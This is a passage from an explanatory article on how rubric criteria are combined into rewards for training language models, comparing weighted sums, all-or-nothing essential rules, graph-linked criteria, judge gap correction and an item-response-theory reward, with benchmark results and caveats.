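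Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest loss. The team trained one model on responses for all four domains, choosing the best of six samples for each prompt by rubric score. At 8 billion parameters, this model lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, although its training included science prompts. But it gained 11.5 points on ResearchQA, the best result of any method at that size. Even within science, a model can learn to cover many more rubric criteria while getting worse at choosing the right answer. Part of the GPQA-Diamond loss, though, could come from a change in how the model states its choice.

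The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 on HealthBench's appropriateness criteria, well above the untrained model. The team concludes that the data does harm only when it is used as an additive reward. But picking the best of six responses pushes a model towards high rubric scores much less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding up the criteria.

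### Other ways to combine criteria

Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric writers that omitting an essential item invalidates a response, but under their weighted sum the response loses only that item's points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a rule that enforces the idea by setting the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. In the boric acid example, the response with the wrong answer would drop from 0.81 to 0, and its advantage from +0.54 to −0.92. But the correct one-line answer would also score 0, because it lacks the second essential item, the explanation of polarity. A rule this strict depends on rubric writers marking very few items as essential.

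*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a less drastic approach and connects the criteria in a graph, so that failing one criterion can reduce the credit for others that depend on it.

Outside medicine, the evidence for strict rules is mixed. He et al. got a higher average score on AdvancedIF by rewarding a model only when it met every criterion than by rewarding it for the share it met. The model rewarded for the share did almost 17 points worse on complex single requests, but eight points better on instructions from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4).

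Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's influence also depends on how differently the judge scores responses that meet it and responses that don't. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the responses that meet a criterion. If it also passes 5% of those that don't, the gap is 0.90. If it passes 70% of them, perhaps because it accepts any mention of the topic, the gap is 0.25, and the criterion has just over a quarter of the influence it would have with the larger gap. However, using correct labels to equalise the gaps reduced the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly, from 75.3% to 70.3% with one judge, partly because the correction magnified the judge's noise.

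*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a method from educational testing. A small network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is the quality level that best explains the pattern of passes and failures, so two responses with the same number of points can get different rewards.

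With Qwen3.5-4B, the new reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science criteria. The median response was also shorter on every dataset. With two other models, the average changed by only −0.2 and +0.1 points. On the outside benchmarks, HealthBench for the medical policies and ResearchQA for the science ones, the new reward beat the weighted sum by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so leads that small could easily be due to chance.
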